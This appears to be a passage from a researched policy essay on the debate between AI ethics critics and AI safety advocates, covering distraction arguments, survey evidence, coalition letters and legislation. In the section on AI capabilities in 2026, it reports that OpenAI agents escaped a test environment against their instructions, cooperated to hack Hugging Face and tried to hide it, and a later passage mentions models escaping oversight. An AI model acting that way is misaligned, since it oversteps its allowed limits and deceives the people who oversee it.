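The journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed out that polls showed Americans more worried than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions were blocking data centers, and that the public had cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He attributed much of this opposition to left-liberal arguments about labor, energy and the use of artists' work without consent. He suspected that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate.

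Later events supported him on the politics. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, reported that American voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centers in November, and all but one went against the industry's facilities. But Kagan-Kans had asked whether the left's beliefs about the technology are true, and a popular movement can be wrong about that.

Merchant calls the technology "sophisticated" rather than fake in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), and worries about the companies that use it. In a podcast with Jon Bateman, *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), he presents AI at work as the latest in a long history of bosses using new machines to weaken workers.

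An example is the easiest way to test the charge of contradiction. Suppose a company employs 100 people to answer complaints and buys a chatbot that can resolve 40% of them. It fires all 100, and 60% of the complaints go unanswered. If customers can leave, the company will lose business until it rehires about 60 people. If they can't leave, as with a state benefits office, the complaints may stay unanswered and all 100 jobs may stay gone.

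Bad software can therefore destroy jobs, so Doctorow is not contradicting himself. The host Kelly Hayes introduced Merchant on *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted* by asking what happens when a technology "doesn't have to work particularly well to remake the world". But bad software cannot do the work of the people it displaced. A critic who thinks AI is useless can consistently predict layoffs, worse service and some rehiring, but not an economy that produces as much as before with far fewer workers. Anyone who repeats executives' forecasts of that economy, as some union leaders do, has to accept that the systems work.

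Kagan-Kans is more persuasive when he argues that people who think AI is a con have only to expose the myth or wait for the bubble to burst. He quotes the magazine n+1, which predicted in fall 2025 that AI's progress, "already slowing", would stall. Within weeks, companies released three models that he credits with bringing AI into daily life. But many of the people he criticizes were not waiting. Merchant's examples include a California bill on how managers may use AI, the No Robo Bosses Act.

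### Preparing for large effects either way

Catherine Bracy, who works on technology policy at the California group TechEquity, mostly agrees with Kagan-Kans about the politics but thinks both sides are arguing over the wrong question. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy writes that for political purposes it doesn't really matter whether AI is as world-shaking as its makers say. She argues that AI is already changing society and that the left needs a program that covers "both what it is now and what it could be". TechEquity leads a coalition of more than 40 labor, civil-rights, consumer and other groups that campaigns in California on the assumption that AI will have profound effects.

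Bracy complains that the left talks about corporate power and "algorithmic bias" while conservatives talk about children, marriage and what it means to be human. Dismissing the technology makes this problem worse, because it is hard to tell a compelling story about something you have called unimportant.

Bracy is right about many laws. A rule that lets people appeal when software rejects them for an apartment makes sense however capable the software is. But lawmakers deciding how much unemployment insurance the country will need, or whether to ban superintelligence, have to ask what AI systems can do.

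### What AI can do at the end of 2026

By December 2026, AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. Models still produce confident-sounding falsehoods, and their developers cannot be sure they will follow instructions. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, cooperated, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. They did this although their instructions prohibited going online, according to Leigh Phillips's article in Jacobin.

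These facts count most against the strong version of the argument in "The AI Con". Chatbots may produce their answers one word at a time, but such systems still do work that employers used to pay programmers for. The narrower prediction that AI will make many jobs worse has held up better. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, published in September, Merchant (2026) wrote that AI was mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them.

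The July incident also weakens the argument that fears of losing control are premature because AI systems do not work. The agents were able to break into another company, yet they did not do as they were told. Even if Khlaaf is right that the companies had told their models to carry out cyberattacks, the models were able to carry them out.

Raji and colleagues' evidence about particular products still holds even though other AI systems can now prove theorems. Those systems don't improve the bad fraud-detection software a state agency bought in 2015. Many of the tools in civil-rights cases are simple scoring formulas, and buyers should still ask whether they work.

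Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits much of 2026, because slow organizations can delay the effects of even very capable models. But the exception they allow, AI that improves itself, now matters a great deal. If AI speeds up AI research enough, capabilities could advance too fast for the slow adaptation their optimism depends on.

### The argument that extinction talk distracts

Critics who say extinction talk is a distraction differ on what it diverts. In 2023 Meredith Whittaker said that a "ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. Joy Buolamwini worried that money and legislators' time would go elsewhere. The editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

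Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the fullest argument that extinction talk distracts, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that governments pass only so many laws each year, researchers have limited time, and money goes to whatever society treats as a priority. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so one subject can crowd out others. They conclude that making extinction risk a "global priority", as AI researchers and executives asked in a 2023 statement, must take something away from work on surveillance, biased decisions and jobs. They point out that a large asteroid could also destroy humanity, yet governments spend little on stopping one because they judge other problems more pressing.

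Richards and colleagues also describe how extinction talk could do harm even if attention were unlimited. Limits on publishing AI models might make sense to someone who fears a rogue system, but they could make it harder to see how the models work or to prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues do not want research on existential risk to stop. They object only to ranking the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

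Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, also warned in 2023 that futuristic predictions could crowd out immediate challenges. People in the industry therefore make Claim 5 too, and it can be useful to a company that doesn't want the government to regulate its most advanced models.

Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, applies the claim to AI executives. He objects that Altman and Amodei describe an existential threat as though they were bystanders and someone else should prevent it. He calls this "a misdirection play", which combines claim 5 with claim 6, that extinction talk serves AI companies.

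*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the argument that extinction talk distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment. ChatGPT, it notes, could have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction. Even if extinction talk did attract investment, more money for AI would not necessarily mean less concern about bias. The paper concedes that executives who call for self-regulation could distract lawmakers, but anyone blaming extinction talk for this would have to show that it made those executives prominent.

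The accusation of distraction is older than the current argument about extinction, and critics have used it against one another. In 2018 the legal scholar Julia Powles and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in "The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence" that work on bias treats a social problem as a technical one and leads people to ask how to fix a system instead of whether to build it. Making face recognition more accurate for Black women, for instance, could make it easier for police to watch them.

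Powles and Nissenbaum argued that fairness research distracts from other issues, roughly as fairness researchers later argued about AI safety. Both arguments depend on the claim that attention to one subject comes at the expense of another, and that claim needs evidence.

### Tests of public attention

The largest test so far of whether extinction talk distracts is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short summary, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about either immediate harms, such as bias, or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content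 but not in tone.

The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If extinction talk distracts people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who read the extinction headlines.

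| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
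| Their impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upward. Six of the seven changes are increases, contrary to the distraction claim, though only one increase is clearly different from zero. The one decrease was in how serious people thought immediate harms would be. It narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in the third, larger experiment.

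This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But the participants read five headlines in one sitting, and the researchers then asked them directly about immediate harms, a reminder that newspaper readers don't get. People can rate every risk highly, whereas an editor has limited space on the front page. The researchers also had some participants rank the risks, which forces a choice, but in their short article they judge the distraction claim by the ratings.

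A smaller survey had similar results. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs a course on AI safety, published a participant's survey of 82 students. Students who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about bias (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match). Those who answered the safety questions first supported policies against bias somewhat more strongly. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47, and the effect of question order in a survey is weak evidence about the effect of years of news coverage.

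Google searches are a rough record of attention over a longer period. An analysis from late 2023 compared searches about existential risk with searches for 14 AI ethics topics, people and organizations, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and those for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Searches about copyright fell by 0.3, and those about AI ethics by 0.1. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

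Searches for Bender may have risen because journalists who write about extinction also call critics of extinction talk. The analysis assumes that only interest in AI affects both kinds of search, which its author conceded is surely false. The author also works in AI governance, which is closer to the safety side.

Extinction talk may also hold attention less well than both sides suppose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when the message is about nearby harms such as losing a job. If that is right, extinction talk wastes its advocates' effort more than anyone else's.

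Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction on the front pages in September 2026. At a meeting with a member of Congress in New Jersey that month, Barrett heard neighbors ask about the resources data centers use and also about self-improving machines taking over the world. Merchant wrote that fear of extinction might help the movement against big technology companies, but two weeks later argued in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026) that the story was crowding out others and suited OpenAI and Anthropic. Six weeks after that, voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they had the chance. Extinction talk had evidently not made them forget local harms, though some may have voted against data centers because they feared extinction.

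### Money and regulators' time

These tests measure what the public thinks, but Buolamwini worried about what funders and legislators do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, regulation and institutions' agendas.

Published foundation grants don't show a collapse in funding for work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two years. In November 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

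But a rise in funding doesn't rule out diversion. Suppose foundations spend $10 million on AI in one year, $4 million of it on bias, and $20 million the next year, $5 million of it on bias. Bias researchers have 25% more money, but their share has fallen from 40% to 25%. Whether fear of extinction helped them depends on how much foundations would have spent without it, which the grant totals don't show. If that fear brought in all the new money, bias researchers gained $1 million from it. If ChatGPT would have brought in the new money anyway, they would have received $8 million at their old share, so they lost $3 million.

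The evidence is mixed on whether extinction talk distracts governments from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs along with more extreme dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". At Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four roundtables on risk were about extreme dangers and one was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

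Britain's AI Security Institute later shifted away from ethical concerns, as claim 5 would lead us to expect, but it turned to cyberattacks as well as catastrophes, and cyberattacks are a present harm. The sharpest American retreat from work on discrimination, President Trump's 2025 order on disparate impact, had a different cause, and it is hard to name a loss on that scale that extinction talk caused.

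Researchers could settle much of this with records that institutions already keep. Regulators know how many staff work on each subject, which cases they open and how long the cases take. Legislatures publish their hearings. Researchers could compare agencies that took up extreme risks after 2023 with similar agencies that did not, using figures from before and after. They could also check whether foundations that started AI safety programs cut their grants for civil-rights work, compared with foundations that never started one. These comparisons would still miss the conflict between laws that Richards and colleagues describe, since a rule against publishing models can make an audit harder without shifting any money or staff.

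## Joining or refusing campaigns with AI safety groups

Many organizations that have never published a view on superintelligence have had to decide whether to sign someone else's letter about it. Their choices are public, so anyone can compare what they sign with what they write themselves. But organizations also sign statements to please an ally or annoy a common opponent, and they rarely agree with every line.

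### A California bill and its backers

The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that aimed to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down.

The sponsors of California's SB 1047 included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organization had published the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the political arm of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income and against monopolies. The bill also included whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would have let researchers work without depending on big companies. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and the National Organization for Women urged Governor Gavin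 Newsom to sign it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for critical decisions, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Many fairness researchers would make a similar objection.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who study AI policy, had recommended this kind of alliance in their 2021 paper "Bridging the Gap". They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had noticed that judges often agree on a ruling without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, two people can both want to protect an endangered species, one because it may yield a medicine and the other because God made it. Stix and Maas thought that people worried about AI's near-term harms and people worried about its long-term harms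 could cooperate on selected policies for their own reasons.

Supporters of the campaign to halt data center construction give different reasons for it. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that the purpose of the pause is "to ensure the safety of humanity". National Nurses United, which backs the same bill, warns in *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the industry wants to use AI to share patients' records with immigration agents.

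### Defending state laws

The broadest cooperation has been against federal limits on state AI laws. In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws as part of a budget bill. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organized a letter against the ban, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The group says more than 140 organizations signed, including the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the Alphabet Workers Union, the American Federation of Musicians and Mozilla.

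The next month the AFL-CIO (2025) and 32 national labor organizations sent the Senate their own letter. The electricians' union and National Nurses United both signed, although they take opposite sides on data centers. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. Supporters then tried to add one to a defense spending bill, and more than 250 groups, including SAG-AFTRA, opposed it (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*).

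President Trump also issued an executive order against state AI laws. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published civil-rights groups' replies in *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*. In it, the National Action Network called the result "injustice dressed up as 'innovation'" and pointed out that states have often led civil-rights enforcement.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Their draft would have stopped states from regulating AI developers in most ways, while requiring more transparency from the largest ones. More than 130 groups, including AFSCME and the AI Now Institute, opposed it in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They accepted that the transparency rules were worth having but wrote that Congress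 could pass them separately. The presidents of the AFT and the flight attendants' union rejected the draft more bluntly, with a "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*.

The ACLU listed privacy rules, antidiscrimination requirements and AI safety laws among the protections states could lose. Anyone who defends the states' power to regulate AI therefore defends all three, including any they dislike. Mozilla opposed SB 1047 in 2024 because it feared the effect on openly published models, yet a year later it signed letters defending California's right to pass another such bill. AI Now's signature likewise shows only that it prefers the states' laws to the federal draft.

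Safety groups have also signed letters about labor. The Economic Policy Institute published one to Congress about employers' use of AI and the risks of discrimination, lost privacy and a greater imbalance of power between employers and workers. The Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI, which all campaign on AI safety, signed it with the AFL-CIO, AFSCME, Data & Society and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The letter said these risks "are not new", a point many critics have made to safety advocates for years. Signing required little of the safety groups, so it is weak evidence of their priorities, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they consider present harms a distraction.

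### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, held a meeting in New Orleans to ratify principles that participants had written at earlier workshops. It published them in March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Hardin (2026) explains in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the 33 principles cover human control, concentrated power, children and families, individual liberty, and companies' responsibility for harm.

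The endorsers want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. The institute had used almost the same words in an October 2025 statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The declaration also calls for an off-switch on powerful systems and a ban on designing AI that can copy itself, improve itself without human control or resist shutdown.

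Most of the rest could have come from the critics. The endorsers oppose AI monopolies, government bailouts of AI companies and undue industry influence over regulation. They want democratic support for decisions about how AI changes work, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. A principle called "Capability Honesty" would require companies to describe accurately what their systems can do, which addresses claim 3, that AI's abilities are oversold. In the preamble, the institute attacks "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, much as Gebru and Torres attack transhumanists. Gebru and her co-authors had called the institute longtermist three years earlier.

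The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the AFT and SAG-AFTRA endorsed the declaration. So did the Economic Security Project, Public Citizen, Common Cause, TechEquity, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which in 2023 had asked regulators to halt new GPT models. Conservatives and religious groups joined them, including the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist.

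These endorsements contradict claim 4, that loss of control is not a realistic danger, less clearly than they seem to. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's New Orleans text agree "with the spirit" of its principles. Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology and democracy, signed with a written note that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work. Since there are 33 principles, an actors' union may have signed to get synthetic media labeled, and a parents' group to protect children. People who think superintelligence is impossible also give up nothing by agreeing to ban it.

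Meredith Whittaker, who dismissed existential risk as a "ghost story" in 2023, signed the declaration as an individual. She may have changed her mind about existential risk, or she may have signed because of the declaration's strong principles on privacy and monopoly. She runs the foundation behind Signal, the private messaging app, and has long criticized the power of big technology companies.

An organization's endorsement also doesn't always represent its members' views. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute backed a prohibition on superintelligence in March, but the resolution that the federation's delegates adopted in June doesn't mention the subject. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, also signed the declaration but declined to support a halt to data centers. Such a halt would soon put electricians out of work, while banning a technology that nobody sells yet threatens no union member's job.

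By May 2026, many well-known critics had not endorsed the declaration, including Gebru, Bender, Hanna, Mitchell, Buolamwini, Crawford, Narayanan and Kapoor. Neither had AI Now, DAIR, the ACLU or the Leadership Conference. They did not need an invitation, because the institute let anyone sign through its website, and the list includes a bus driver and several schoolchildren. Some may never have considered signing, though, and some organizations rarely endorse other people's declarations. Reasons for refusing are known only for those who explained them.

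### The ban on superintelligence

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Senate leaders a less ambiguous letter on September 16. Its signers wrote that the most advanced AI systems "present substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Common Cause, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, and the political arms of Demand Progress and the Economic Security Project signed the letter with the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

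Those consumer and democracy groups therefore signed a denial of claim 4. Their reasons for acting also included claim 2, that the root cause is power. They argued that companies had broken the public's trust too often to set their own safety rules, and asked for binding government standards and independent audits. They cited models that had escaped human oversight that summer as evidence for both points. Like the groups that had defended state laws, they wanted Congress to let states go further.

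A week later, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders' office, defines superintelligence as a system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

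The broader half of that definition makes the ban hard to support for symbolic reasons. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) reports that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Critics who think such statements are hype would have to say that the bill bans nothing yet, but its pause would stop the most expensive training runs whether or not the statements are true.

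In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the supporters Cappelletti (2026) names are people who build AI. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and did not want anyone to take that gamble. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. The article names no union or civil-rights organization as an endorser.

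Sanders has friends in both movements, so the lack of prominent endorsements from them is notable. The presidents of the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and the largest teachers' union had spoken alongside him about AI in April. According to the AFT, a speaker there said that "the human being" must be in charge of society, "not a robot, and not a chatbot". The Future of Life Institute could have said the same, but a teacher would probably be objecting to software running a classroom rather than warning that it might overthrow a government.

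In a July letter, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and other organizations had asked the House Democrats' commission on AI for mandatory bias tests, protection of personal data, and a law shielding liability for disparate impact from executive orders. They also asked for job training for the communities that AI would disrupt most. These measures would apply to software now in use, most of which the superintelligence bill would not cover.

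Writers on the left disagreed about the plan. Leigh Phillips defended it in Jacobin, but Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, had already accused the party of panic. Writing in the American Prospect, a progressive magazine, they suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because the companies were spending investors' money so fast, and asked why lawmakers couldn't use existing laws. If they are right about the companies' finances, a pause would help the firms that Sanders calls oligarchs. That would not make it a bad idea, since a rule can benefit a company and still protect everyone else.

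### Campaigning in the elections

Two progressive organizers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, lead the Guardrails Alliance, a political committee supported by tech workers and unions, according to Blavity. *Who we are* describes the group's supporters as union members worried about jobs, parents worried about children, AI safety researchers, and progressives who have long fought for civil rights and against corporate power. Thomas said this coalition could stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology industry, which is the strongest form of claim 2.

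Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the committee began a campaign on October 7, 2026, against candidates from both parties who have the AI industry's backing. The same day, a group called Guardrails Action wrote to candidates, promising "active, mobilized opposition" to any who would not commit to safety regulations, according to Gold (2026) in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*.

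A threat to withhold votes works whether voters fear extinction or higher electricity bills. A candidate who loses a close race can't know which fear decided it, and may not care. But once elected, lawmakers have to write specific rules, and Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* expresses doubt that opponents of the industry can stay united at that point. Local activists may lose interest once they have stopped the data center near their homes.

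### Those who refuse

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna have repeatedly and publicly refused to ally with AI safety groups. In December 2025, after Bernie Sanders warned in the Guardian of AI's dangers to civilization, the newsletter of their podcast, "Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000", published *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (Muldowney, 2025). Sanders had also written about the economy, the environment and children's education, but Muldowney accused him of giving a platform to "boosterism".

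The following spring Sanders held a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, called it the latest stop in his "descent into doomerism". They apply claim 6, that extinction talk serves AI companies, even to a politician who wants to tax those companies and halt their data centers. In their view the speaker's motive doesn't matter, because anyone who warns about superintelligence still tells the public that the industry can build it.

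Bender and Hanna (2026) returned to the subject after the November elections in *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*. Voters had rejected data centers and the industry's favored candidates, and in the hosts' view, leading Democrats had responded by moving closer to technology companies and to "AI safety" "grifters". The title refers to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill on construction permits. Critics told Time that it was a "massive giveaway" to the data center industry.

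AI Now also sent Congress a statement on that bill, which the hosts recommend. But the bill is about building permits and isn't a safety group's campaign, so the statement is not a refusal to work with one. AI Now's distance from the safety movement shows more clearly in its absence from the declaration and its argument that talk of extinction helps companies sell untested weapons software. Still, it has signed a letter defending state safety laws.

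Refusing an alliance means giving up practical help. Sanders wants to stop new data centers, and so do Bender and Hanna, who celebrated the election results. Turning down a senator who could help suggests that they hold their view of extinction talk strongly. An organization gives up much less by agreeing to a popular list of principles, and the institute's own March poll found that 69% of likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe. A public refusal is therefore better evidence of belief than a signature, though this refusal is evidence only about two hosts and their newsletter.

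Critics who refuse to join these campaigns argue that laws tend to reflect how lawmakers describe a problem. If Congress thinks the danger is a machine more capable than people, it will write rules for a few laboratories and may never regulate the software landlords use to score tenants. Supporters of joining reply that the groups in the alliance have kept pressing their own demands. The unions that endorsed the declaration went on fighting over wages and state laws, and the Leadership Conference signed a letter with safety groups and still made its own case for bias testing.

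The table shows a varied record. "Absent" means only that a name was missing from the declaration as of May 2026.

| Organization or person | Group | Signed or backed | Opposed or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Labor | State-law and workplace letters; its Tech Institute endorsed the declaration | Does not back a data center moratorium |
| AFT | Labor | Declaration; state-law and workplace letters | Opposed the Great American AI Act |
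| SAG-AFTRA | Labor | SB 1047; declaration; state-law letters | None found |
| National Nurses United | Labor | 2025 state-law letter; data center moratorium | Absent from the declaration |
| Leadership Conference | Civil rights | Workplace letter with safety groups; its own letter on bias | Absent from the declaration |
| ACLU | Civil rights | Its own statement defending state laws | Absent from the declaration |
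| CAIDP | Civil rights | Declaration | None found |
| AI Now Institute | Critical theory and STS | 2026 state-law letter | Absent from the declaration |
| Data & Society | Critical theory and STS | Workplace letter with safety groups | Absent from the declaration |
| Meredith Whittaker | Critic of the industry's power | Declaration, as an individual | None found |
| Buolamwini, Gebru | Fairness research | None found | Absent from the declaration |
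| Margaret Mitchell | Accepts part of the catastrophic-risk case | None found | Absent from the declaration |
| Bender and Hanna | Critics of AI hype | None found | Publicly rejected Sanders's work with safety advocates |
| Economic Security Project | Progressive group outside the five | SB 1047; declaration; September letter to the Senate | None found |

### A trade that could divide them

Agreements of the kind Stix and Maas describe are easiest to keep when nobody has to choose between the partners' reasons for supporting them. Congress could force a choice by offering strict federal rules for the most powerful models if states gave up the right to regulate AI. Someone who fears losing control of AI most might accept, because a national rule would bind every American laboratory. But a civil-rights lawyer would lose the state laws against biased software at a time when federal agencies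 have largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine.

The Great American AI Act was a mild version of this trade, since it paired transparency rules for the largest developers with limits on the states. The groups that opposed it said any future offer from Congress would have to provide far stronger protections than the state laws "on each area it would erase", so good rules on superintelligence could not make up for losing rules on hiring. The safety groups that signed the September letter took a compatible position when they asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. That position has been easy to hold so far because Congress has not offered them strict rules in exchange for giving it up.

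## What papers and surveys show about shared beliefs

Some organizations have put their positions on public record by signing or rejecting letters, but most people who count as critics of AI safety have done neither. Many of them are researchers, who have written thousands of papers and answered a few surveys.

Neither kind of evidence directly shows which of the seven claims the critics share and which ones outsiders merely attribute to them. Finding that out requires asking critics what they believe and asking outsiders what they think critics believe. A paper shows only what its authors chose to write about for a particular audience.

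### How often ethics papers discuss AI safety

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety. They took 1,775 from every year since 2018 of FAccT and AIES, the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they gathered the other 1,780 from an earlier collection and from the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

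They had an AI model, GPT-6 Luna, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score is 1 if a paper never mentions the other field and 4 if it is mainly about that field's positions. The integration score is 1 if a paper stays within its own field or treats the other only as an opponent, and 4 if it builds an approach that serves both. A 3 or a 4 counts as high, which gives four ways of engaging:

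| Way of engaging | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% (24) | 2.71% (48) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% (21) | 2.14% (38) |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% (26) | 0.34% (6) |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers are disengaged. Among the ethics papers, 75% never mention AI safety and another 21% mention it without going further. Of the remaining 71 or so, 26 are confrontational, rejecting safety researchers' way of framing the problem. Another 24 are "coexistence" papers, which combine topics from both fields but hardly discuss their disagreements. That leaves 47 ethics papers that discuss AI safety's positions at any length. The confrontational papers are more than half of those, but only about one in 70 of all ethics papers.

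The word "disengagement" makes the result sound more hostile than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their method puts every paper with two low scores in that group. A study of racial bias in lending would fall into it simply because it covers a different subject. This matters because other researchers have begun to cite the four categories, as in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of experts in both fields.

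Even the 26 confrontational papers need not share a belief. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's two examples of confrontation are the doubt about loss of control in "The Fallacy of AI Functionality", which is close to claim 4, and Gebru and Torres's argument that a focus on future threats obscures present harms, which is claim 5. A researcher could accept either and reject the other.

### What the engaged papers say

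A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the 163 papers from both fields that were not disengaged. It recorded 1,254 instances of a paper taking up a particular risk or remedy and classified the paper's stance in each. Papers endorsed the risk or remedy in 70.89% of instances, accepted it with conditions in 26.32%, only described it in 1.44%, and contested it in 1.36% (about 17 instances).

These figures suggest that outright denial is rare, but they don't show that 71% of critics accept the case for catastrophic risk. A paper that endorses ten concerns about discrimination and contests one about superintelligence still adds ten endorsements to the total. Also, more than half of the 163 papers come from the safety side.

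About 44% of both the confrontational and the bridging papers discuss how people should anticipate and describe catastrophe. The two kinds of paper therefore argue about the same subject and reach different conclusions. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers discuss who should have the knowledge and authority to supervise AI, compared with one of the 21 bridging ethics papers. With so few papers, that difference could be due to chance.

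The most common theme is doubt about what tests of AI systems can prove. It appears in about 75% of the ethics papers and 76% of the safety papers that Sol read. Ethics researchers complain that benchmarks don't define what they measure, and safety researchers worry that a tool meant to detect whether a model is being truthful may detect something else, such as the word "not". This overlap is the best evidence that the two fields share a belief, and that belief isn't one of the seven claims.

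### How far to trust the scores

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of Luna's decisions by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons persuasive. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but their scores were no longer independent of the model's.

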